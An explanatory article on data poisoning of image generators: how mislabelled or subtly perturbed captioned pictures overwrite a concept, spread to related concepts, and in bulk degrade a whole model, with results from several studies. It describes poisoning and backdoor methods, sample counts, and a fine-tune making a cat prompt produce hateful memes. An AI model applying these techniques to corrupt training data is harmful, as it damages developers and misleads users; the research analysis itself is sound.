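# Poisoned data, synthetic data and the spread of damage through a foundation model

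## How a model learns what words mean, and how its data can go wrong

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks. The name comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples include GPT-3, a language model, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Much of the data comes from the web, and nobody looks at most of it. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), a study of attacks on image generators, puts their training sets at 500 million to 5 billion captioned pictures. Collectors typically do little more than run an automatic filter for captions that do not match their pictures.

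A model learns what a word like "dog" means from the training samples paired with it. Those samples may be misleading ones that someone planted on purpose (data poisoning) or the output of another model (synthetic data). Either can do damage beyond a single word. Poisoning enough words at once can ruin an image generator's output altogether, and successive generations of models can degrade when they train on the output of earlier ones.

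Training from scratch starts with random values for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Shan and colleagues cite 150,000 GPU-hours, or about $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion, the family of open image generators used in most of the poisoning experiments. Because training from scratch is so expensive, developers often train an existing model further on newly collected data, which is called continued training. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 each came from an earlier version in this way. Fine-tuning is the same operation with a narrower purpose; *Foundation models in brief* (2022) describes it as adjusting the model to a specific task with limited labelled data. In both cases, the new data is tiny compared with the original data. Researchers use the terms loosely: *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024)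 uses "fine-tuning" for an update of Stable Diffusion with 50,000 general-purpose captioned pictures, which Shan and colleagues would call continuous training.

### One picture and its caption

Suppose Stable Diffusion's training set contains a photograph with the caption "a dog running in snow". Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to reduce the computation needed for training, mainly by not working on pixels.

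An image encoder first compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers, called the latent. A matching decoder can rebuild the picture from that grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, one of the settings Rombach and colleagues tested, a 512 by 512 pixel photograph becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Developers train the encoder and decoder together once, then reuse them. All the Stable Diffusion 1.x models share one pair, and the 2.x models keep the same encoder and change only the decoder.

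A text encoder turns the caption into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder along with the rest of the model, but Stable Diffusion uses an already trained one from CLIP. The poisoning experiments keep both this text encoder and the image encoder fixed, so false captions can change only the network between them.

That network is the denoiser. The training program adds random noise to the latent, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and hands the result to the denoiser together with the encoded caption. The denoiser has to estimate the noise. Its error on this one sample is

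‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, ε̂ the denoiser's estimate, zₜ the noisy latent, t the noise level and c the encoded caption. Training adjusts the weights so that this error shrinks on average over the whole dataset. The caption helps because a heavily noised picture could be almost anything, and the word "dog" makes some estimates better than others. Nothing in the formula checks whether the caption is true. If pictures of cats keep arriving with the word "dog", the error shrinks when "dog" comes to point to cats.

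To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, and the denoiser removes it over a number of steps (50 in the experiments of Ding and colleagues), with the user's prompt in place of the caption. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

Words and image regions meet in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. For every place in the noisy grid, such a layer computes a query, a vector that describes what is there so far. For every token it computes a key and a value. It compares the query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

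softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query or key. The mix should come mostly from "dog" where the animal's body is taking shape, and mostly from "snow" in the background. Averaging a single token's weights over the denoising steps and laying them out over the picture gives a cross-attention map, a greyscale image that is bright where the word had most influence. When Ding and colleagues gave an unpoisoned model the prompt "a photo of bird", the map for "bird" showed the outline of a bird. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026), a review, describes the same layout, though not all newer generators follow it.

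A concept here is what a common word such as "dog" or "cubism" stands for, as the model has learned it. Concept alignment is the match between the word and what the model produces for it. Papers on image generators often shorten this to "alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values. The match is imperfect even when nobody has tampered with the data. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested Stable Diffusion on words with more than one meaning, such as "lavender" where the prompt clearly meant the colour, and found that it produced the wrong meaning in 63.0% of cases. They suspect the text encoder is the cause. Rescaling parts of the cross-attention reduced the rate to 15.9%, so at least some of these errors can be corrected inside the denoiser.

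A language model learns by predicting the next token. At each position in a training text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. "Barked" becomes likely after "the dog", and "Paris" after "the capital of France is". *A Case for Business Process-Specific Foundation Models* (2022) says that such models learned the structure of language from billions of sentences. They learn facts and word meanings in the same way, as associations between tokens, and a false sentence shifts the probabilities by the same procedure as a true one. Results from image generators can't establish whether a false association then spreads to neighbouring ones, because a text-only model has no link between words and image regions to break.

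### Poison and synthetic data

An attacker can poison an image generator without access to its training process. In Shan and colleagues' set-up, the attacker posts captioned pictures on the web and waits for someone to scrape them.

The crudest poisoned sample is a dirty-label one, such as a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. Anyone who compares the two can see the mismatch, although on a web page the caption may be in the alternative text, which a browser shows only when the picture fails to load. In a clean-label sample, the picture and caption appear to match. The attacker takes a real photograph of a dog with an accurate caption and changes its pixels slightly, so that the image encoder places it near a picture of a cat. If F is the encoder, x the dog photograph and x′ a picture of a cat, the attacker searches for a small change δ that minimizes ‖F(x + δ) − F(x′)‖² while keeping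 the visible difference within a set limit. A person still sees a dog, but the denoiser receives only the latent, which is close to that of a cat.

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a few marked pixels, and then gives the output the attacker chose. Several backdoor attacks on image generators also assume that the attacker can alter the denoising steps or the training loss, which requires much more access than posting pictures. Poison without a trigger, such as Nightshade (the name of both the attack and the paper), changes the model's response to everyday words. Either kind of poison can be clean-label or dirty-label.

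Synthetic data can be accurate. Developers have used captioning models to replace poor web captions, which Shan and colleagues mention as a way of improving data. But a generator is also a convenient source of poison. Ding and colleagues made the pictures for their dirty-label samples by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "a photo of" the wrong object. A sample is synthetic if a model generated it, and it is also poisoned if someone planted it to do harm.

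### CLIP score and FID

Most evidence from image generators is reported as one of two numbers, and both have quirks that affect how much readers can trust that evidence.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web to give a picture and its own caption similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used this similarity to grade machine-written captions for a given picture. Work on image generators instead grades the picture against the prompt. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), for example, averages the cosine similarity of the two vectors over all the generated pictures.

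A cosine can run from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues mostly observed values between about 0 and 0.4, and multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch the range. The figures in the poisoning papers appear to be plain cosines. Shan and colleagues report 0.33 for an unpoisoned SDXL (a larger Stable Diffusion model) and 0.20 for a model that outputs only random noise, so a drop of 0.05 is more than a third of the way to noise. Instead of an average, Ding and colleagues report the share of pictures that score above 0.236. They set this threshold at the 10th percentile of an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so about one in ten of that model's pictures counts as a failure. The measurement is also somewhat circular, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its prompts through a text encoder from CLIP, and the score and the model may therefore share blind spots.

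The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, leaves prompts aside and compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, passed both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and took the mean m and the covariance C (a measure of spread) of the features in one of its last layers. With m′ and C′ for the real pictures, the distance is

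‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Lower values are better. The value rose steadily as Heusel and colleagues added more noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces. Shan and colleagues report 15.0 for unpoisoned SDXL and 49.4 for random noise, the same two models as above.

*CADMA* (2026) still calls FID the dominant benchmark for image generation, but criticism of it has become severe. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted random noise until its mean and covariance matched those of real photographs, and the noise got an FID of 24.7. Held-out real photographs got a worse score, 58.6. That comparison used only 512 pictures per set, and sample size alone changes FID a great deal. In another of Chen's tests, the FID between two sets of real pictures was 24.3 with 2,000 pictures in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. This makes FID values from different papers hard to compare.

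The noise trick is probably no reason to discard Shan and colleagues' figures, because a damaged generator does not tune its output to match FID's statistics. A more serious weakness here is that FID measures how far apart two sets of images are, but not how they differ. A model whose pictures have become too similar can get the same value as one whose pictures have become too scattered. Ding and colleagues consider FID an ineffective measure of visual quality and use an aesthetics score instead.

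### Three ways to get a dog wrong

Give a healthy generator the prompt "a dog" ten times, and it draws ten different dogs.

After a successful attack on the concept "dog", the model draws cats when asked for a dog. The cats may be well drawn, and "a bicycle" still produces bicycles, but the model links the word "dog" to the wrong animal. The cross-attention map for "dog" now shows the outline of a cat. The CLIP score for this prompt should fall, while an FID taken over many prompts should hardly move.

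Model implosion is the loss of meaningful output for concepts in general, whether or not they were poisoned. The prompts "a dog" and "a bicycle" both produce noise or an incoherent mess, even though nobody poisoned the bicycle data. Ding and colleagues describe the maps of an imploded model as scattered random noise with no recognisable object. Both measures should get worse when a model implodes.

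Model collapse can happen without an attacker. If each model trains on pictures made by the previous one, then after several generations the prompt "a dog" still produces dogs, but they all look alike. Each picture would still match the prompt, so the CLIP score may stay high. Ding and colleagues distinguish collapse from implosion by timing. Poison takes effect after a single round of training, whereas the collapse they cite took on the order of hundreds of rounds. Sameness is only one symptom, and authors disagree about how much decline counts as collapse.

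### A small fraction of what?

Shan and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to poison one concept, such as "dog", has to outweigh only the clean samples for that concept and its close relatives, not the whole training set. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" goes with only about 0.1% of them. Older work on image classifiers suggested that an attacker had to control more than 5% of the whole training set to install a backdoor, and about 20% to do indiscriminate damage. If those shares applied to a model that trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, nobody could poison it.

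The poison ratio, the share of samples that are poisoned, has three possible denominators: the concept's own data, the fine-tuning set, or all the data the model has ever seen. Two experiments show how much the ratio can vary. Shan and colleagues updated models with 100,000 clean pairs and, in a typical attack, added 100 poisoned pairs for one concept. Ding and colleagues used 50,000 pairs in total and poisoned up to 500 concepts, with 40 samples for each. The percentages below are calculated from their figures, and the first row also assumes that "dog" is as frequent in the update as in LAION-Aesthetic.

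| Poisoned samples as a share of | 100 samples, one concept ("dog") | 40 samples for each of 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| the concept's own data in the update | about 50% | about 57% for a word as frequent as "dog" |
| the whole fine-tuning set | 0.1% | 40% |
| all data the model has ever seen | about 0.00002% (of some 600 million pairs) | about 0.01% (of more than 170 million pairs) |

Even "the concept's own data" is ambiguous. Shan and colleagues attacked existing models that had already been trained on an average of 986,000 clean samples per concept, so 100 poisoned samples equal about 0.01% of that total. For a model trained from scratch, they found that an attack succeeded, on average, with poison equal to 2% of the clean data related to the concept.

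A claim that "a small fraction" of poisoned data is enough to damage a model is therefore meaningless unless its author specifies what the fraction is of. The same hundred pictures are half of the update's data about dogs and roughly one part in six million of all the data the model has trained on. The share of all data indicates how little an attacker has to get onto the web. The shares of the fine-tuning set and of the concept's own data are far larger, and they are more informative about how much the false captions influence the update relative to the true ones.

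## How one concept is overwritten, and its neighbours with it

A hundred poisoned pictures can make up half of an update's data about dogs because so few captions mention dogs. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity, and their attack, Nightshade, depends on it. They treated each noun in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic as a concept and found that over 92% of these concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the roughly 600 million captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. Words that users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, often put in their prompts are only somewhat more common. Among ten such words, the share of captions ranged from 0.22% for "night" down to 0.0087% for "alien", or about 52,000 pictures.

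A model also learns what a word means from pictures of related things, so pictures of wolves and puppies teach it something about dogs. To allow for this, Shan and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to turn each word into a vector and measured the straight-line distance between the vectors. They counted two words as related if the distance was below 4.8, a threshold they took from the distances between synonyms. Even with related words included, more than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures.

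These counts matter because poison for "dog" has to outweigh only the clean samples for that word and related words. A picture of a red bicycle does little to keep the model drawing dogs. Shan and colleagues checked this on 15 objects with different frequencies. Rarer concepts were easier to poison, and the count that included related words predicted the poison's success better than the count for the word alone. Poison aimed at "dog" also harms "wolf", as one might expect if clean pictures of wolves help to protect "dog".

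### Overwriting "dog" with mislabelled pictures

Shan and colleagues first tested plain dirty-label samples, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs, on four image generators. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million captioned pictures from the Conceptual Captions dataset. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were existing models that they trained further. They attacked 121 concepts, of which 91 were everyday objects and 30 were art styles.

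The researchers measured the attack's success in two ways. They ran a CLIP classifier over the generated pictures and counted those it did not assign to the concept in the prompt. They also asked 185 people, recruited online, to rate how accurately the prompt described each picture, and counted the two lowest ratings as successes. Both measures count failures to draw a dog without establishing that the model drew a cat instead, although the paper's example pictures do show the replacement. Before any poisoning, all four models drew the right concept more than 92% of the time, so an unpoisoned model can produce a "success rate" of up to 8%.

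In the model trained from scratch, each concept had an average of 2,260 clean samples, including those for related concepts. With 500 mislabelled samples, the attack succeeded 77% of the time by the CLIP measure and 82% by the human measure. With 1,000, it succeeded 92% and 98% of the time.

The three existing models needed only slightly more poison, although they had learned each concept from 986,000 clean samples on average. The success rate reached about 85% with 750 poisoned samples and passed 90% with 1,000. Past training on clean pictures of dogs evidently gives a model little protection once it is training on new data.

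The crude attack takes 500 to 1,000 samples per concept. One determined person could post them all online, but a trainer who compares pictures with captions could find many of them.

### Why a hundred samples can be enough

The optimised version of the attack needs about 100 samples. On SDXL, that many made the model fail on the poisoned concept 85% of the time, and 200 raised the failure rate to 96%. The attack worked about as often when Shan and colleagues asked for a dog in a new setting or in a painter's style as when they used the bare prompt "a dog". It had changed what the word stands for in the model, not just the output for one phrase.

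Part of the gain comes from making the poisoned samples alike. Clean samples for "dog" vary a great deal. One shows a terrier on a sofa, another shows a cartoon, and a third shows mostly a garden but has a caption that mentions a dog. Training on each one changes the model's weights in a somewhat different direction, and many of these changes cancel out. If every poisoned sample instead pairs the word "dog" with a clear picture of a typical cat, the changes all go in the same direction and add up.

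A rough count makes the argument more precise. Suppose each of N poisoned samples moves the relevant weights towards "cat" by an amount a, and each of M clean samples moves them back towards "dog" by a smaller average amount b. The poison wins when

N · a > M · b, or N > (b/a) · M

The amount of poison needed should then grow linearly with the amount of clean data. Shan and colleagues found this when they varied the amount of clean data in models trained from scratch. The poison needed averaged 2% of the related clean data, which is the slope of the line. On this simple reading b/a is 0.02, so one optimised sample counts for about fifty clean ones. Crude mislabelled pictures were far less effective in the same kind of model. It took 500 to 1,000 of them against 2,260 clean samples, or 22% to 44%, so each counted for only two to five clean ones.

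The 2% figure doesn't carry over to existing models. Two per cent of 986,000 is nearly 20,000, and yet 100 samples were enough for SDXL. The old clean pictures take no part in an update and survive only in the values of the weights. The clean data in the update itself can't explain the number either, since it probably includes only about 100 dogs, and 2% of those would be two pictures. Most likely, the hundred samples reflect how much training it takes to move weights that already draw good dogs, with the competing samples playing a smaller part. (The paper's appendix gives 50,000 clean pairs for the update, half the number in its main text, so the update may have held even fewer dogs.)

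The optimised samples are also clean-label, so a person sees a dog, but the latent resembles that of a cat. To the denoiser, such a sample is therefore almost the same as a mislabelled one, and it has the same effect. This helps the sample pass human inspection, but it makes the poison depend on how a particular encoder compresses pictures.

### From "dog" to "puppy"

After Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" in SDXL with 200 samples, the prompts "puppy", "husky" and "wolf" also failed, even though nobody had written a false caption about puppies. The researchers call this effect bleed-through.

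The cross-attention formula offers an explanation. The text encoder stays fixed, so "dog" and "puppy" keep their vectors, which lie close together. A cross-attention layer multiplies each vector by a matrix of learned weights to get the token's value, the information that it passes on to the picture. Poisoning changes that matrix by some amount Δ. The effect on "puppy" is then

Δ · v(puppy) = Δ · v(dog) + Δ · (v(puppy) − v(dog))

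where v(puppy) and v(dog) are the two vectors. The first term on the right is the change that turns dogs into cats. The second depends on the difference between the vectors, so it is small when they are close, and "puppy" then undergoes nearly the same change as "dog". For "bicycle" the difference is large, and the formula leaves open what happens. A real denoiser has many such layers with other operations between them, so this is only an outline, but it predicts that the damage should weaken with distance.

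Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 concepts. They grouped them by distance from the poisoned concept and applied the CLIP measure to each group. The results for SDXL, averaged over attacks, were as follows:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failures with 100 samples | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
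| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| more than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Synonyms typically lie within a distance of about 4.8 of each other, so "puppy", for example, should fall in one of the two groups nearest to "dog". With 100 poisoned samples for "dog", concepts in those groups fail 69% to 76% of the time, nearly as often as "dog" itself. An attacker who poisons "dog" therefore also damages most closely related concepts without extra work. The attack is also harder to avoid, because a user who notices that "dog" no longer works and types "puppy" instead will probably still get a cat.

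Damage drops sharply after a distance of 6. Between 6 and 9, the failure rate is 22%, still well above that of an unpoisoned model. Beyond 9, it is 5%, which is within the normal range because clean models miss up to 8% on this measure. The 5% is therefore not evidence that the poison affected the 1,929 unrelated concepts in that group.

Adding poison samples damages concepts further from the poisoned one, at least between 100 and 300 samples. Over that range, the failure rate for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 rises from 22% to 55%, while the rate beyond 9 barely changes.

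This pattern also explains why a general quality check can miss the attack. Weighting the failure rates in the table by the number of concepts in each row gives an overall failure rate of about 6% at 100 samples, compared with 5% for the unrelated concepts alone. A trainer who tests the model on a broad mix of prompts would see almost no change, even though "dog" is ruined and about twenty of the most closely related concepts fail often or most of the time.

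### Links that distance misses

Poisoning one concept can damage related concepts even when the text encoder places them far apart. The encoder places "fantasy art", a genre, far from "dragon", a creature. But when Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on "dragon" and on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known painter of fantasy scenes. It still responded normally to a prompt for the style of Van Gogh.

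A likely reason is that the model learned these phrases from overlapping sets of pictures. Covers of fantasy novels have captions that mention dragons, the genre or the painter, so the denoiser may use much of the same computation for all of them, even when the words are far apart. The main text supports this only with example pictures, so it is unclear how common such links are. The table is therefore a rough guide. Some of the rare failures in its last row could come from such links, and an average over 1,929 concepts would hide them.

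A better measure might compare the pictures a model draws rather than the words. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this in a separate study of poisoning, *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 so that a harmless prompt, "a photo of a cat", produced one of four hateful memes, such as an antisemitic caricature. With 20 poisoned samples, the generated pictures closely resembled the memes, and for some memes five samples were enough. The pictures for "a photo of a dog", which the researchers had not targeted, also closely resembled the memes, which they call a side effect.

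To find the cause, they had the unpoisoned model generate 100 pictures for each of two prompts. They used an image encoder called BLIP to compare every picture in one set with every picture in the other, and took the average cosine similarity as the conceptual similarity of the two prompts. For the prompts "cat", "dog", "truck" and "airplane", the side effects grew weaker as similarity to the targeted concept fell. But all the similarities were fairly high, with even "truck", the concept least like "cat", scoring 60%. Both "truck" and "airplane" also produced pictures that resembled the meme.

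Wu, Yu and colleagues conclude that conceptual similarity is an important cause of the side effects. Their evidence for a trend is thin, since each comparison has only three concepts besides the targeted one, but it is consistent with the much larger test by Shan and colleagues, which measured both similarity and damage differently. Together, the two studies make a good case that damage spreads from one concept to others that are similar to it within the model.

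### How local is the damage?

The two studies seem to disagree about how far the damage spreads. Shan and colleagues found that unrelated concepts failed no more often than in a clean model. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that poisoning "cat" also damaged images of trucks and airplanes. With 20 poisoned samples, the FID over 2,000 ordinary prompts worsened from 40.4 to 91.9 for the worst of the four memes. With 50 samples, it reached 160.3 in one case.

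The most plausible explanation is the poison ratio. Shan and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned samples into a large update of clean pictures. Wu, Yu and colleagues considered an attacker who controls the fine-tuning, and their basic attack trained only on poisoned samples. It included no clean pictures of trucks or airplanes to correct the model when the change aimed at "cat" began to affect those concepts. In Shan and colleagues' update, a change that spoiled trucks would have increased the error on every clean picture of a truck, and training would have counteracted it.

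Another of their experiments supports this, because the effects of a clean picture spread to other concepts as the poison's had. When they added one correctly captioned picture of a dog to the 20 poisoned samples for "cat", the model drew proper dogs again. It also drew proper trucks and airplanes, although it had received no new pictures of either. The FID fell from 91.9 to 49.4, fairly close to the original 40.4. The attack on "cat" weakened slightly too.

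Clean samples therefore help keep concepts intact, and even one can protect a surprising number of them. Most of the attacks that should worry a developer resemble the case of Shan and colleagues, because an outsider who posts pictures on the web can't remove the clean data around them. In that case, poisoning a single concept ruins it, most of its close relatives and some looser associates, but leaves the great majority of prompts unaffected. Shan and colleagues got a very different result when they poisoned hundreds of concepts at once.

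### Tests on newer models

All the results so far come from models from 2022 and 2023, mostly in the Stable Diffusion family. Many newer image generators use a diffusion transformer, in which the denoiser consists of transformer layers like those of a language model. One example is FLUX, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024.

Overwriting also works on FLUX. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, fine-tuned three models on 12,500 captioned pictures that included 125 poisoned samples for each of 25 concepts. With ordinary mislabelled pictures, FLUX failed on the poisoned concepts 100% of the time, against 93% for SDXL and 85% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In one example, the prompt "cow" produced sunflowers.

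This confirmation is useful but not fully independent, because several of the researchers also worked on Nightshade. The poison made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, far more than in the single-concept tests of Shan and colleagues. The score again counts every picture that does not show the right concept, so a model with general damage would also score highly. However, the researchers report that the generated pictures often matched the intended replacement, which is evidence against general damage.

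Developers of newer generators commonly have a captioning model replace the web captions, which also corrects ordinary mislabelled samples. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues were mainly interested in poison that survives this step, so they altered pictures to make the captioning model itself write the wrong caption. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 these samples worked better than ordinary mislabelled ones, with a failure rate of 95% instead of 85%. The altered samples initially gave the model a larger error, and the researchers suggest that each one therefore changes the weights more. That would fit the rough count above, in which a sample's influence depends on how strongly it pulls on the weights. On SDXL and FLUX, however, the two kinds of sample worked about equally well, so the advantage may not be general.

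The effect grows with the number of poison samples. In the same paper's tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the failure rate was 9% with no poison, 58% with 25 samples per concept, 82% with 50 and 89% with 100. The rate rose most steeply over the first 25 samples, and there is no sign of a threshold below which the poison is harmless.

Clean-label poison is less certain to work on new models. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues expect samples made for one model to have little impact on others, because the attacker has to know how the target compresses pictures. Shan and colleagues had been more optimistic about their own attack, which still succeeded more than 70% of the time when they made the poison with one of their four models and used it on another. Those models are close in age, and neither result shows whether the same samples would work on FLUX.

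The most recent test of how damage spreads is a partial reproduction of Nightshade. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, poisoned a diffusion model with 100 mislabelled pictures of pets and measured how far the vector for each prompt had moved, using the score

1 − cos(f(x), f′(x))

where f(x) is the vector of prompt x before the attack and f′(x) the vector after it. The prompts about dogs, the poisoned concept, moved most. Prompts about cats moved less, and unrelated prompts hardly moved. The pictures for the cat prompts also matched their text less well than before. This is the same order that Shan and colleagues found, but the experiment differs from theirs in an important way. The score compares the outputs of the text encoder, and it would be zero for every prompt if that encoder had stayed fixed, as it did in the original attack. Chen and Zhu must therefore have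 allowed it to change, so their result supports the general pattern without repeating the original test.

The same paper studies in more detail a backdoor attack on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack makes the model produce a chosen style or object when a prompt contains a trigger character, and Chen and Zhu looked at what happened to prompts without the trigger. When the target was black-and-white photography, "a black and white photo of a cat" could come out in colour. The attack moved the vectors for prompts about black-and-white pictures 9.4 times as far on average as those for unrelated prompts. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and only 1.5 when it was "dog". Pictures also matched their prompts significantly less well after the attack for prompts related to the black-and-white style, but for prompts related to "dog" they found no significant difference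 from unrelated prompts.

Styles may therefore have wider neighbourhoods than objects, which would fit the "fantasy art" example. A style can apply to almost any subject, so it overlaps with many more prompts. Chen and Zhu tested this only in the text encoder, so it is unclear whether it also holds for poison in the denoiser.

Another version of the attack trains only a vector for one new token and changes no other weights. With this version, outputs for prompts about black-and-white photography, a neighbouring concept, stayed almost unchanged. This strongly supports the idea that neighbouring concepts are damaged because they share weights with the target.

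Chen and Zhu's results also confirm that broad tests can miss damage to specific prompts. Earlier work on this backdoor had reported that the average CLIP score fell from about 0.30 to 0.28, which looks harmless. For some black-and-white prompts, Chen and Zhu measured a fall of 0.10, about a third of the score.

None of this shows how far damage spreads in a diffusion transformer. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the spillover from "dog" to "wolf" and "puppy" and attributes it to shared structure among the word vectors, but cites Nightshade as its evidence. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the distance table for FLUX or any similar model. We might expect somewhat different results from FLUX because it uses an additional text encoder, which may place words at different distances from one another, and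 because it processes prompt tokens and image patches together instead of in separate cross-attention layers. Its weights are still shared among many concepts, so some spread to related concepts seems likely.

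## What happens when hundreds of concepts are poisoned at once

Two poisoned concepts can coexist in one model without interfering. Shan and colleagues used 100 samples to make "dog" produce cats and another 100 to make "fantasy art" produce impressionism. A prompt that mentioned both then produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. But a model with 250 poisoned concepts gets worse at drawing almost anything, not just those concepts and their close relatives.

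### One hundred samples per concept

Shan and colleagues drew nouns at random from the training captions and made 100 optimised samples to poison each one. They tested this on two of the models from their single-concept tests, SDXL and the model they trained from scratch. They generated 20,000 pictures from the captions in MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and calculated the average CLIP score and the FID.

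| Poisoned concepts | SDXL: CLIP score | SDXL: FID | Trained from scratch: CLIP score | Trained from scratch: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.22 | 44.2 |

Random noise scores 0.20 and 49.4, so SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts is hardly better than noise on either measure. With 250, it is already worse than AttnGAN, a 2017 image generator, which scores 0.26 and 35.5. The model trained from scratch declines similarly, but it takes about twice as many poisoned concepts to lower its CLIP score to the same level.

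The example pictures are consistent with these scores. None of the attacks targeted "a person", "a painting" or "seashell", but the pictures for all three were noticeably worse with 250 poisoned concepts. With 500 to 1,000, they looked like random noise. "Seashell" is the strongest evidence of the three that the damage spreads to distant concepts, because the text encoder places it far from most others.

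Some MSCOCO captions probably contain poisoned words or closely related ones. Because the scores are averages over all the captions, they don't show how much of the damage falls on unpoisoned concepts.

### Forty samples per concept

Ding and colleagues scored poisoned and unpoisoned concepts separately. Four of the five had also worked on Nightshade, so their study is a follow-up from the same laboratory, not an independent replication.

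In every run, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 captioned pictures, replacing some of the clean pairs with 40 poison samples for each poisoned concept. They picked the concepts at random from the 500 most frequent nouns and gave each one a random replacement, such as "hat" for "apple". For a dirty-label sample, they paired a real caption that mentioned an apple with a generated picture of a hat. For a clean-label sample, they used the Nightshade software to alter a picture of an apple.

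The researchers tested each model on 1,000 nouns, half of which were never candidates for poisoning, and generated five pictures for each using the prompt "a photo of" followed by the noun. Accuracy is the share of pictures with a CLIP score above 0.236. Utility is the share that also score above 6.5 on an automatic estimate of how attractive a picture is. They added the second condition because some meaningless pictures passed the first.

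| Poisoned concepts | Type of poison | Accuracy, unpoisoned concepts | Accuracy, poisoned concepts | Utility, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.90 | – | 0.884 |
| 100 | dirty-label | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.576 |
| 250 | dirty-label | 0.435 | 0.427 | 0.416 |
| 500 | dirty-label | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.356 |
| 100 | clean-label | 0.717 | 0.810 | 0.663 |
| 250 | clean-label | 0.625 | 0.604 | 0.552 |
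| 500 | clean-label | 0.548 | 0.584 | 0.473 |

Clean-label poison is weaker, but it also damages unpoisoned concepts. Which concepts are poisoned seems to matter little. When Ding and colleagues poisoned 500 less common nouns, ranked between 1,500 and 2,000 by frequency, utility on a separate set of unpoisoned nouns was 0.392, compared with 0.375 when they poisoned the 500 most common.

These numbers don't show the sudden collapse past some threshold that the word "implosion" suggests. With dirty-label poison, poisoning the first 100 concepts lowered utility by 31 points, the next 150 by 16 and the last 250 by only 6. The drop in Shan and colleagues' CLIP scores per added concept also shrinks as more concepts are poisoned. Neither group gives overall scores for these models with between 2 and 99 poisoned concepts, so it is unclear where the general damage begins.

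The cross-attention maps deteriorate as well. Ding and colleagues followed two unpoisoned words, "seashell" and "balloon", that were not close in meaning to any poisoned concept. As they raised the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500, the maps for both words gradually turned into scattered noise. At 500, the map for the poisoned word "apple" showed neither a hat nor an apple, and the map for the unpoisoned word "turtle" showed no visible object either. In prompts with two objects, such as a book under a clock, the maps for the two words became very similar, which suggests that the denoiser no longer distinguished between them.

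The aesthetics scores suggest less extreme damage than the maps do. With 500 dirty-label concepts, 35.7% of the pictures matched their prompt, 76.6% passed the aesthetics test, and 35.6% did both. About 41% were attractive by this measure but did not match the prompt, and only 23% failed both tests. Noise should fail an aesthetics test, so either the measure is unreliable for damaged pictures, or many of the pictures show something coherent that doesn't match the prompt. The noisy maps are compatible with the second possibility, because a map shows only where a word influences the picture, and a model could still draw a decent picture without using the word.

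### Other versions of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed in almost the opposite way. With 100 concepts poisoned with dirty-label data, 85.4% of its pictures still matched the prompt by CLIP score, but only 28.8% passed the aesthetics test, down from 95.0%. Utility fell from 0.891 to 0.181. Ding and colleagues found that many of the pictures were a single block of colour. Such pictures are unlikely to match their prompts, so the CLIP threshold probably lets through many bad pictures from this model.

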